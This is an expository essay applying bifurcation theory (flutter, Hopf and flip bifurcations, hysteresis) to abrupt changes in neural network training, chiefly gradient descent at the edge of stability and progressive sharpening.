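# Do sudden shifts in trained AI behavior fit the bifurcation framework?

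## What a bifurcation is and what the analogy with AI requires

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behavior that occurs when a parameter passes a critical value. The textbook case in engineering is a structure in a steady wind. When a bridge deck or an iced cable moves sideways, its motion changes the angle at which the air meets it. For some shapes, the resulting force points the same way as the motion, so the wind adds energy to the structure while friction removes it. At low wind speeds, friction removes more energy than the wind adds, and disturbances die away. The wind adds more energy as its speed increases, until at a critical speed the gain equals the loss and the net damping is zero. Above that speed, the net damping is negative, so small disturbances grow and the structure oscillates even though the wind is steady. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems*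 (2022) attributes the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge to aeroelastic flutter, an instability of this kind.

AI systems also change abruptly. A neural network's error can fall steeply after a long plateau, and a model in training can quickly take up a behavior it had hardly shown before. Bifurcation theory could in principle let developers calculate the threshold beforehand and work out whether turning a setting back would also reverse the behavior, but only if these shifts are bifurcations in the engineer's sense and not merely sudden.

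### States, eigenvalues and stability

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it does next. For a swaying block, these are its displacement and velocity. For a neural network in training, they are all of the network's adjustable numbers, which can run to billions. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, treats two kinds of rule for how a state x changes. In continuous time, the rule gives the rate of change, dx/dt = V(μ, x). In a step-by-step system, it gives the next state from the current one. Both rules depend on a control parameter μ, a quantity that someone can vary smoothly and hold fixed while the system settles. A steady state is one that the rule leaves unchanged, and it is stable if the system returns to it after any small enough disturbance.

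The eigenvalues of a steady state determine whether it is stable. Close to the steady state the rule is almost linear, and one can usually find directions in which a deviation evolves independently. In continuous time, a deviation along such a direction changes as e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue of that direction, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, σ ± iω, in which case the deviation spirals, rotating at frequency ω while it shrinks or grows at rate σ. The steady state is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. In a step-by-step system, each step multiplies the deviation by λ, so the steady state is stable if every λ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. If λ is −0.9, for instance, each step moves the system to the other side of the steady state and 10% closer to it.

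The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Crawford reviews, justifies this linear test. As long as no eigenvalue lies exactly on the boundary between decay and growth, the linear picture is qualitatively right near the steady state. Behavior there therefore cannot change in kind until an eigenvalue reaches the boundary. Bridge engineers use the test directly. *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks* (2022) raises the wind speed in steps, solves for the eigenvalues at each step, and sets the flutter limit at the speed where at least one eigenvalue's real part turns positive.

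For a simple enough structure, one line of algebra gives the critical wind speed. *Nonlinear Dynamic Interactions between flow-induced Galloping and Shell-like Buckling* (Thompson and Sieber, 2014) models a rectangular block on a pivoted rod. The structural damping is c = 0.1. The air contributes a negative damping of ½ × 1.067 × p × v, where v is the scaled wind speed, p = 0.1 is the density of the air relative to the block, and 1.067 is the slope of the sideways air force, modeled on wind-tunnel measurements. The two cancel at the critical speed v = 2c/(1.067p), or about 1.875. Doubling the structural damping doubles the critical speed to 3.75.

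How the eigenvalues reach the boundary determines the type of bifurcation. In a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state loses stability through a complex pair of eigenvalues, and a self-sustained oscillation begins. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hopf bifurcation* requires a single pair ±iω₀, with ω₀ above zero, on the imaginary axis at the critical parameter value. Under mild further conditions, exactly one cycle then branches off from the steady state. Thompson and Sieber's block undergoes galloping, a Hopf bifurcation that essentially involves one mode of motion. Flutter is also a Hopf bifurcation, but it involves at least two modes. In step-by-step systems, the counterpart is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. A steady state in these systems can also give way to jumping between two points when a real multiplier passes through −1. This is called a flip bifurcation, or period doubling,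 and steady states in continuous time cannot lose stability this way.

### Soft onset, hard onset and hysteresis

Eigenvalues show when a steady state loses stability. What replaces it depends on the nonlinear terms that the linear test leaves out. For a Hopf bifurcation the essentials fit into one equation for the amplitude r of the oscillation:

dr/dt = μr + ar³

Here μ is the net damping with its sign reversed, so it measures the distance from the threshold, and a is a constant. The resting state is r = 0.

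If a is negative, the cubic term opposes growth, and for positive μ the two terms balance at r = √(μ/|a|). With a = −1, the amplitude is 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.2 at μ = 0.04. This is called soft onset, or a supercritical bifurcation. Above the threshold, the new behavior grows continuously from zero, and it shrinks back along the same curve when μ falls. An experimenter who samples μ coarsely may well still record a jump, because a square root rises vertically at its starting point. Buffet is a self-sustained unsteadiness of the airflow over a wing near the speed of sound. For one well-studied airfoil, it starts softly as the airfoil's angle to the flow increases. *Transonic Buffet Modeling via Invariant Manifolds* (2026) describes a single complex pair of eigenvalues crossing the boundary while all the others keep negative real parts, after which the fluctuations in lift grow smoothly.

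If a is positive, the cubic term adds to the growth, and above the threshold nothing in the equation stops it. Real systems do stop somewhere, so one adds a stabilizing term of higher order. Kartofelev (2024), in *Lecture 7*, uses

dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵

Apart from r = 0, the steady amplitudes satisfy μ + r² − r⁴ = 0, which is quadratic in r² and has solutions r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2. The plus sign gives a large, stable oscillation. The minus sign gives an unstable one, which exists only for μ between −1/4 and 0 and separates the disturbances that die out from those that grow.

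| μ | Resting state | Unstable oscillation | Stable oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | stable | none | none |
| −0.25 | stable | the two merge at 0.71 | the two merge at 0.71 |
| −0.10 | stable | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 0 | loses stability | merges with rest | 1.00 |
| +0.10 | unstable | none | 1.04 |

Suppose μ rises slowly from −0.3. The system stays at rest until μ = 0 and then jumps to an oscillation with an amplitude of about 1, since no smaller stable oscillation exists. This jump to a distant state at the threshold is called hard onset, and here it occurs through a subcritical bifurcation. If μ then falls back below zero, the oscillation continues, and its amplitude declines to 0.71 at μ = −1/4. There the stable and unstable oscillations meet and vanish, and the system returns to rest. Hysteresis is this gap between the point where the oscillation starts, μ = 0, and the point where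 it stops, μ = −1/4. Inside the gap, a strong enough push can start the oscillation early. At μ = −0.1 a displacement beyond 0.34 is enough, although every eigenvalue of the resting state still indicates stability.

Hard onset can also occur without an oscillation, as in a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable steady state and an unstable one approach each other, merge and disappear. The standard example is dx/dt = μ + x², which has two steady states for negative μ and none for positive μ. Past the threshold, the system has to move to whatever other state exists, however far away.

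Kartofelev points out that the eigenvalues cross the boundary in the same way whether the onset is soft or hard, so they can't be used to predict which it will be. That depends on the sign of the coefficient a, and computing it takes second and third derivatives of the rule of motion. Modest changes in circumstances can reverse the sign. Thompson and Sieber reproduce results based on wind-tunnel tests in which a block with sides in the ratio 2:1, long side along the wind, starts to gallop softly in slightly turbulent air and abruptly in a steady stream. When a block of the same proportions is turned broadside to the wind, the resting state never loses stability, but a large oscillation is also possible, and only a big push would reveal it.

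Even a clean experiment can fail to settle the type of onset. In *Aeroelastic instability of cantilevered flexible plates in uniform flow* (2008), Eloy, Lagrange and colleagues clamped thin plastic plates in a wind tunnel, raised the wind speed slowly until a plate fluttered, and then lowered it in small steps until the fluttering stopped. One plate began to flutter at a scaled speed of 10.3 and stopped at 8. Hysteresis that wide suggests hard onset, but the amplitudes followed a square-root curve, which is characteristic of soft onset, and most numerical models also predicted soft onset. Eloy and colleagues considered it possible that the hysteresis was an artifact. They had only the wind speed to vary, could hold it constant, and could easily repeat the sweep. The same protocol for a large AI model would take a training run, or a good part of one, at every setting.

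### Why a few directions are enough

Center manifold reduction makes a theory with a single amplitude r adequate near a threshold, even though a bridge can deform in many ways and a neural network has far more weights than a bridge has modes.

Suppose a system has a hundred directions, one with an eigenvalue of −0.01 and the rest with eigenvalues of −5 or below. After one unit of time, a deviation along the slow direction has shrunk by 1%, while deviations along the others have shrunk by more than 99%. From then on, the position along the slow direction determines the positions along the fast ones. The state therefore moves on a curved surface called the center manifold, and the motion on that surface determines whether the steady state survives.

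This is an exact theorem at the threshold. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Centre manifold*, the surface has as many dimensions as there are eigenvalues on the boundary, and an analogous result holds for step-by-step systems. One dimension therefore suffices for a saddle-node or a flip, and two for a Hopf bifurcation, whatever the size of the full system. Crawford stresses that the restriction loses nothing essential locally, but nobody knows in general how large that neighborhood is. The dominant modes near a threshold also need not be the important ones far from it, so the reduction is of little use for describing the distant state that a hard onset leads to.

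### Training as a dynamical system

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The update is w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where w stands for the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Weight decay also pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for them called the reward, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

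Gradient descent is a step-by-step rule whose state is the weights, so it has multipliers like any other such rule. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses the fact that these multipliers equal 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss along a given direction. Because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, the curvatures and multipliers are real numbers. At a steady state, plain gradient descent on one fixed loss can therefore undergo a flip but not a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, so a literal counterpart of flutter requires something more than this basic setup.

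Networks with many more weights than training examples tend to have a continuous surface of equally good solutions instead of isolated ones. Along that surface the curvature is zero, so the same formula gives a multiplier of exactly 1. Many directions are therefore always on the stability boundary, and the textbook one-dimensional center manifold reduction does not apply directly. Gan separates motion along the surface from motion across it, and finds the flip in the motion across it.

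### Four questions for each case

The comparison with the bridge yields four questions to ask about any sudden change in an AI system.

1. Is there a control parameter that varies smoothly and that one could hold fixed?
2. Does something steadily drive the change?
3. Do a few directions dominate the behavior near the transition?
4. Does a stable state actually gain or lose stability?

The question about driving distinguishes a steady force from a brief one. A gust can throw a bridge deck sideways without any threshold being involved, and the movement ends when the gust does. In a Hopf bifurcation, the energy supply is constant and the oscillation comes from the structure itself. In training, the gradient of a fixed loss or the pressure of a fixed reward can act as a steady wind, while a corrupted batch of data that makes the loss spike once is like a gust.

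Researchers can measure whether a few directions dominate. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) study recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Near a bifurcation of that activity, under conditions they specify, the effect of small weight changes concentrates in one direction, or in two for a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. They also warn that this concentration can occur without an exact bifurcation. It is therefore supporting evidence for a bifurcation but does not establish one by itself.

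Showing a change of stability is the hardest part. Researchers usually track an order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes the state before a transition from the state after it. The amplitude r is one, and a model's accuracy can be another. A jump in an order parameter shows that something changed, but not necessarily stability. To show a change of stability, one has to identify the steady state and then find an eigenvalue reaching the boundary, or at least a symptom of this, such as recovery from small disturbances that slows as the threshold approaches.

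### What plays the part of wind speed

There are three candidates for the control parameter in AI. A training setting, such as the learning rate or the strength of weight decay, fits the definition best, because one can fix it, train until the model stops changing, and move on to the next value. The composition of the data, such as the share of examples with a certain flaw, also works, because it can vary smoothly between runs and stay constant within each. With either one, if every run starts from fresh weights, the experiment shows only the state that training reaches from that start. Testing for hysteresis requires raising the parameter and then lowering it, continuing each time from the weights already trained, as Eloy and colleagues did with their wind tunnel.

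Training time cannot literally be the control parameter of a bifurcation, even though it is the horizontal axis of many plots of learning. The parameter has to be held fixed while the system settles, and nobody can hold time fixed. Time can only stand in for some other quantity that drifts as training proceeds.

Whether there is a slowly changing control parameter depends on which system one means. At the training level, the system is the training process and its state is the weights, so the parameter has to be something else that drifts, such as the curvature of the loss around the current weights. At the network level, the system is the trained network, whose activity unfolds while the weights stay fixed. The weights are then the control parameters, and training moves them gradually, so training time can reasonably stand in for a parameter. This partly answers the objection that a learning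 network has no bifurcation parameter. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, makes the same distinction between bifurcations of the optimizer and bifurcations in the dynamics of the trained model.

A drifting parameter makes any experiment harder to interpret. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) discuss a condition for treating the parameter as fixed. It must drift much more slowly than the slowest direction decays, and that direction must decay much more slowly than the rest. They see no general reason for a given system to satisfy this condition. It also becomes harder to satisfy near a threshold, because the slowest decay rate goes to zero there.

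Even when a control parameter drifts slowly, the visible change is delayed. Thompson and Sieber simulated a structure as the wind speed rose through the critical value, and it stayed near rest well beyond that value. Starting the ramp earlier lengthened the delay because disturbances had more time to shrink beforehand. Itin found the same effect in training. He analyzed gradient descent with momentum, which averages successive gradients, using a ratio that equals 1 at the stability limit. If the ratio rises slowly from 0.5, the weights leave the steady state at 1.08, and if it starts at 0.1, they leave at 1.118. Measurements in a network with a controlled sweep agreed with the theory, and with added noise the result no longer depended on the starting point. A training curve can therefore bend noticeably later than the loss of stability that causes the bend.

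### Why a steep curve is not enough

Processes much simpler than a bifurcation can produce a plateau followed by a sudden rise. Let x follow dx/dt = x(1 − x) from a starting value of one millionth. It stays below 0.1 for 11.6 units of time and passes 0.9 only 4.4 units later. No parameter has changed, and no state has gained or lost stability. The state x = 0 was unstable from the start, and x stays small for so long because it grows exponentially from a tiny value. Someone who sees only the curve could easily mistake the rise for the crossing of a threshold.

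When conditions vary, Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of sudden change, which they apply to the climate. The first is a bifurcation. The second is noise, where random fluctuations push the system out of a state that remains stable throughout. The third is the rate of change, where a stable state moves too quickly for the system to follow. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) keeps this classification.

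Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive of these. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a positive constant and λ rises at a steady rate. For every fixed λ, the state x = −λ − √μ is stable, and its degree of stability does not depend on λ. A system that starts there follows the moving state at a constant distance as long as λ rises at a rate below μ. Above that critical rate, x runs off to infinity. No value of λ is critical, so a search for a threshold in λ would find none.

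Noise and rapid parameter changes, the two alternatives to a bifurcation, both plausibly occur in training. Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from small random samples of the data, which makes every step noisy, and developers change learning rates and data mixtures during a run, sometimes quickly. Interventions can distinguish these explanations from a bifurcation, which a single curve cannot do. Researchers can hold the suspected parameter fixed at values on either side of the supposed threshold and let training settle at each. If the settled behavior differs in kind, and the switch falls at the same value in repeated runs, a bifurcation is the likely explanation. If the shift disappears when the parameter changes more slowly, the rate of change was responsible. If the shift occurs at scattered times while the parameter is fixed, noise is the leading explanation.

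## Gradient descent pushed past its stable step size

The abrupt change that best fits bifurcation theory happens inside the training algorithm. Above a critical learning rate, gradient descent overshoots a minimum of the loss by more at every step. This critical rate has a simple formula, and an experimenter can choose any learning rate and hold it fixed. Near the threshold, a single direction in weight space usually dominates.

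### Where stability ends

Close to a minimum, the slope of the loss along a direction is the curvature h times the distance from the minimum, so a gradient descent step with step size η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh. If ηh is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but lands closer than before. At exactly 2, it lands equally far away on the other side, and above 2 it lands farther away each time. With many directions, the most strongly curved one becomes unstable first. Its curvature, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The minimum is therefore stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η.

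*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl-shaped loss whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is 22.2, and each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to 18.2 and the multiplier becomes −1.2. After 20 steps at η = 0.11, the error has grown 38-fold along the steep direction and shrunk to a tenth of its initial size along the shallow one.

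The minimum loses stability in a flip bifurcation, rather than the Hopf bifurcation seen in a fluttering bridge, because the multiplier passes through −1. This instability requires steps of finite size, since with infinitely small steps the weights would slide downhill without overshooting.

### What decides between soft and hard onset

At the threshold, the linear rule only reverses the sign of a deviation p, so the terms it leaves out determine whether the deviation grows. Near the minimum, a suitable choice of coordinate reduces the motion to

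p → −p + c₁p³

where c₁ is the first Lyapunov coefficient. Two steps take p to roughly p − 2c₁p³. If c₁ is positive, the deviation shrinks, and just above the threshold a small, stable two-point cycle exists, so the onset is soft. If c₁ is negative, the deviation grows and the onset is hard. The coefficient does the same job as the constant a in the equation for the Hopf bifurcation, with the opposite sign convention.

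For a loss L with one weight, the general formula that Gan uses reduces to

c₁ = (η/6) × (3(L‴)²/L″ − L⁗)

with all derivatives taken at the minimum. The fourth derivative L⁗ is negative if the loss curves less steeply on both sides of the minimum, and this favors soft onset. The third derivative L‴ measures how lopsided the valley is. It enters as a square, so lopsidedness always favors soft onset. An oscillation in a lopsided valley shifts its midpoint toward the flatter side, where overshooting is weaker.

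The losses log cosh x and x²/2 + x⁴/4 show the difference. The first looks like x²/2 near zero and like a straight line far away, while the second keeps getting steeper. Both have curvature 1 at their minimum, x = 0, so the threshold for both is η = 2. At the minimum, their third derivatives are zero, but the fourth derivative is −2 for log cosh x and 6 for the quartic loss. At the threshold, c₁ is therefore 2/3 for log cosh x and −2 for the quartic loss.

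In a symmetric two-point cycle, each step takes x to −x. For log cosh x, whose slope is tanh x, this means x − η tanh x = −x, or tanh x = 2x/η, which has a nonzero solution only if η is above 2. At η = 2.2 the solution is x ≈ ±0.55, and two steps multiply a small deviation from the cycle by about 0.41, so the cycle is stable. For the quartic loss, the same condition gives x² = 2/η − 1, which has a nonzero solution only if η is below 2. At η = 1.9 the solution is x ≈ ±0.23, and two steps multiply a small deviation by 1.44, so the cycle is unstable. It separates the starting points that settle from those that diverge.

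| η | log cosh x | x²/2 + x⁴/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | settles at 0 from any start | settles at 0 if it starts within 0.58 |
| 1.9 | settles at 0 from any start | settles at 0 if it starts within 0.23 |
| 1.99 | settles at 0 from any start | settles at 0 if it starts within 0.07 |
| 2.02 | cycles between ±0.17 | diverges from every start except 0 |
| 2.2 | cycles between ±0.55 | diverges from every start except 0 |

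At η = 1.9, the multiplier at the minimum is −0.9 for both losses, so measuring it alone would not distinguish them. Yet gradient descent started at 0.3 converges to the minimum for log cosh x and diverges for the quartic loss.

The two cases also differ in how easily one can undo a crossing. With log cosh x, lowering η below 2 shrinks the cycle to nothing, and the weight settles at the minimum. With the quartic loss, how far η must be lowered depends on how far the weight has moved. Once the weight has reached 0.3, lowering η to 1.9 does not stop the divergence, and η must fall below about 1.83.

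Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, compare the same quartic loss with x²/2 − x⁴/4, which flips the sign of the quartic term. This second loss has a soft onset at η = 2, but raising η further leads to more period doublings and then chaos, and above η = 4 the weight diverges. Soft onset therefore guarantees mild behavior only near the threshold. For log cosh x, the two-point cycle does remain stable at every larger step size, as Song and Yun (2023) show in *Trajectory Alignment*.

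Real losses could plausibly be of either kind. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves that gradient descent does not blow up at large learning rates if the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic around the minimum, as log cosh x does. Mulayoff and Stich object that this assumption fails in many practical problems, such as regression with a squared loss. However, the shape of the loss along one direction does not settle the question.

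### Across the valley and along it

Mulayoff and Stich give an example with two weights:

L = x²/2 + y²/10 + βx²y + x⁴/10

The sharpest direction is x, and the threshold is again η = 2. Along x alone, the loss has the steepening shape that leads to hard onset, but x and y interact. If x alternates between a value and its negative, x² stays constant, and y settles where its own slope is zero, at y = −5βx². The slope along x is then x + (0.4 − 10β²)x³. The cubic term changes sign at |β| = 0.2, and the onset is soft above that. Mulayoff and Stich derive the same boundary from their general criterion, and their simulations match it.

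Earlier work by Chen and Bruna had conjectured that stable oscillation requires a condition on the sharpest direction alone. The example refutes this, since their condition fails for every β. The exact criterion adds up contributions from all directions, and in this form it explains why:

c₁ = (η/2) × g·H⁻¹g − (η/6) × q

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, q is the fourth derivative along the sharpest direction, and g is the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where sharpness increases fastest. The first term is never negative. It is large when the weights can easily move to where sharpness is lower, and flat directions contribute most because H⁻¹ divides by the curvature. Computing the one coefficient in this single-amplitude theory requires information from every direction.

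In a large network, the formula would divide by zero along the flat valley of best solutions. Gan avoids this by treating motion across the valley separately from motion along it. The flip occurs across the valley, where c₁ is calculated from only the directions in which the loss curves. Along the valley, no force pulls the weights back, so they keep drifting instead of shifting and stopping. Over two steps, they move by about ηp² times the slope of the sharpness along the valley, where p is the size of the oscillation. The oscillation thus moves them toward parts of the valley with lower sharpness, where the minima are stable again.

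Song and Yun studied a concrete example, the loss log cosh(xy). Its valley is the line x = 0, and the sharpness at a point on that line is y². If y stays fixed, the product xy follows exactly the one-variable rule for log cosh, with ηy² as the effective learning rate. The weight y therefore acts as the control parameter. With η = 0.08, the stability threshold is y = 5. At y = 5.5, the weight x alternates between about 0.15 and −0.15, while y falls by only about 0.008 per step. The oscillation shrinks as y approaches 5, and training ends at a minimum with a sharpness near 2/η.

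Song and Yun found that runs from different starting points follow the bifurcation diagram of the frozen map, a plot of its long-run states against y. They proved this for two simple networks trained on a single example and observed it in wider and deeper ones. As *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out, the two-point oscillation in these models occurs during the approach to the threshold, and the final state is still a minimum. The long-run behavior is therefore strictly the same kind of steady state as before, and the flip occurs in the system with the sharpness held fixed.

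Gan proves that if η equals the threshold at some point in the valley, gradient descent started close enough to that point converges to the valley. The proof assumes that c₁ is positive and that the sharpness varies along the valley there. It also assumes a spectral gap, meaning that one direction is strictly sharper than all the others everywhere in the valley. Ordinary training often violates this last assumption because several directions reach the threshold one after another. Mulayoff and Stich expect more complicated bifurcations in such cases.

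The theory also gives no general explanation of why c₁ should be positive in real networks. Gan relies on measurements in fully connected networks and on proofs for special families of losses, such as those in *Product-Stability* (2026), which include the common binary cross-entropy loss. Litman's *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) adds a case with squared loss, in which the oscillation in two-layer linear networks of any sufficient width starts from zero and grows with the square root of the distance from the critical learning rate. Litman's simulations match this prediction. These results make soft onset the better guess for real networks.

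### How training reaches the threshold by itself

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness usually rises during training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. A learning rate that starts below the threshold may therefore end up above it. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under about 0.0009.

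Cohen and colleagues then followed a small network at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude. The loss kept falling at first, because the oscillations were too small to affect it much, and then spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200. Training did not diverge, and the loss resumed its decline, with short-term ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200. They call this regime the edge of stability and observed it across many architectures and tasks.

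Changing the learning rate in the middle of a run produced evidence for their reading. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness leveled off near 200, then lowered the learning rate to 2/300, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped once training had returned to the edge. The learning rate, rather than a lack of sharper regions, had therefore caused the plateau. Training can avoid the edge, but it is slow. One run that stayed below the threshold took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 for a run with a larger learning rate.

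This complicates the comparison with a bridge. For the two to match, the wind would have to strengthen until the deck began to flutter, and the flutter would then have to hold the wind at that speed. The learning rate is still a proper control parameter, but doubling it doesn't leave training far above the threshold, because the sharpness settles at about half its former value.

The mechanism behind this is self-stabilization, which Damian, Nichani and Lee described in 2023. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarize it in two equations. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately, each step changes them as follows:

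x → −(1 + ηs)x

s → s + η(α − βx²/2)

α is the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. While s is negative, x shrinks and the sharpness rises. Once s is positive, x grows, and when βx²/2 exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below the threshold, the oscillation dies down and the process repeats.

The two effects balance at s = 0 and x² = 2α/β. In a textbook flip with soft onset, the size of the oscillation depends on how far the parameter is past the threshold. At the edge of stability, that distance averages about zero, and the size depends instead on how strongly the gradient pushes the sharpness up. The gradient is therefore the steady drive here, and it is unusually easy to measure.

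Why the sharpness rises remains an open question. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers have proved progressive sharpening only in reduced models. Litman gives a partial answer with an exact identity. At each step, the loss falls by the squared length of the step times (2/η − r)/2, where r is an average curvature along the step. Because the loss can fall only by a finite total amount, if the squared step lengths sum to infinity, the average of r weighted by those squared lengths must approach 2/η.

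This explains why a run that keeps making sizable steps must take them near the threshold. It doesn't explain why the curvature also rises in runs that take tiny steps and converge, as Cohen and colleagues observed. Gan, writing two months after Litman, still lists the cause of progressive sharpening as unresolved.

### Smooth models of a jagged path

Gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation of gradient descent, assumes infinitely small steps, so it has no edge of stability. Several newer models describe the slowly moving midpoint of the oscillation instead.

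Central flow, which Cohen and other colleagues proposed in 2025, averages over the step-to-step oscillation and the slower rise and fall of the sharpness. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe it as gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Below this limit, the weights follow the ordinary gradient. At the limit, an extra force pushes them toward lower sharpness, with exactly the strength needed to keep the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. The strength of this force also predicts the average squared size of the oscillation.

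The original derivation of central flow was heuristic. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives it as a limit of gradient descent in a very steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor. The oscillation reverses at every step. Self-stabilization takes on the order of 1/√ε steps and drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the size of the gentle slope relative to the steep walls. For ε = 0.0001, these are on the order of 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture because the method matches terms of equal size without bounding the error, and because central flow fails in some artificial examples.

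In the bifurcation framework, a control parameter should change much more slowly than the state it controls. But at the edge of stability, the sharpness and the size of the oscillation both change over the middle timescale, about 1/√ε steps, and each drives the other. So one can treat the sharpness as fixed to calculate when the minimum becomes unstable, but not to predict the behavior that follows.

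Edge Flow retains this middle timescale. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the midpoint of the oscillation, its direction and its size x with three linked equations. The midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the direction turns toward the sharpest one. The size obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where S is the sharpness at the midpoint. Since x needs time to grow, the sharpness overshoots 2/η, falls back and swings around it with decreasing amplitude. Central flow leaves this out because it holds the sharpness at the limit. Marion compared Edge Flow with full-batch gradient descent on four architectures, each trained on a small set of images, and it reproduced both the swings and the spikes in the loss.

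Marion also made the onset gentler in the model by setting a minimum size for the oscillation, so that it didn't have to grow from almost nothing once the sharpness crossed the threshold. This reduced both the overshoot and the loss spike. The result fits Itin's finding that a run leaves an unstable minimum later if disturbances have had more time to shrink beforehand. Marion proposes adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large training runs, but tested the idea only in the Edge Flow model of a small network.

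### Training on small batches

Most of this theory assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. Cohen and colleagues found that with small random batches, the sharpness stays below 2/η instead of leveling off there, and smaller batches lower it further. Someone who plotted only the ordinary sharpness might easily conclude that such training never reaches the edge of stability.

Liao and colleagues explain the gap with the same two equations. Random variation between batches keeps feeding the oscillation along the sharpest direction. If the sharpness were exactly 2/η, the oscillation would grow too large and push the sharpness down. The balance therefore lies below the threshold, by approximately

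ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction. Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ² and so doubles the gap, if nothing else changes. In experiments with three types of image classifier, the measured gaps agreed with the formula.

Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, does level off at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that training with momentum also runs at such an edge. Small-batch training therefore still appears to have a stability threshold, but detecting it requires measuring a different curvature.

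How batches combine to determine stability is less clear. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) calculates the threshold from the linear approximation and finds that smaller batches can only lower it, though it stays very close to the full-batch value at moderate batch sizes. Mulayoff and Stich show that nonlinear terms can make this kind of calculation wrong. In their example, each step randomly uses either the quartic loss above or the gentler loss ax²/2. For a = 0.5, the linear calculation gives a threshold of η = 2.4, but the expected distance from the minimum goes to infinity at any η above 2, the threshold for the quartic loss alone.

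The result can hold even when few runs escape, because a few extreme runs can dominate an expected value. At η = 2.2, a step on the gentler loss shrinks x tenfold, while a step on the quartic loss enlarges a small x by about 20%. A run that starts at x = 0.1 has to draw the quartic loss roughly nine times in a row near the beginning to escape, so well under 1% of runs do. Mulayoff and Stich also prove a converse, that if the learning rate is below the threshold of every possible batch, training is stable in expectation near a minimum that is optimal for all the batches.

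Evidence from language models is recent and less direct. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute for sharpness that takes little compute and reports the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a model with 7 billion parameters. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that evens out update strength across the directions of each weight matrix. In a language model with 130 million parameters, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon approached 2/η at all four learning rates tested, as long as the rate stayed constant. Regis and Chewi have extended central flow to Adam and AdamW, two widely used optimizers, although noise from small batches still has to be treated separately.

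### A change in the optimizer, not necessarily in the model

When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the weights start to zigzag, but the network's answers need not change in kind, whereas a bridge itself behaves differently past its flutter speed. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the loss continued to fall over long periods on both sides of the threshold. By Marion's approximation, the zigzag raises the average loss by half the sharpness times x², or about x²/η at the threshold. Lowering the learning rate removes most of this extra loss because the zigzag then dies away.

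The solution that training reaches can still depend on whether it crosses the threshold. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) analyzes a simple model in which gradient descent stays close to gradient flow if the learning rate is below a critical value. Above that value, it enters the edge of stability and diverges from gradient flow, so it can end at a different solution. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) relates this regime to performance on new data through a bound that depends on the effective dimension of the set over which the weights keep moving, rather than on the number of weights.

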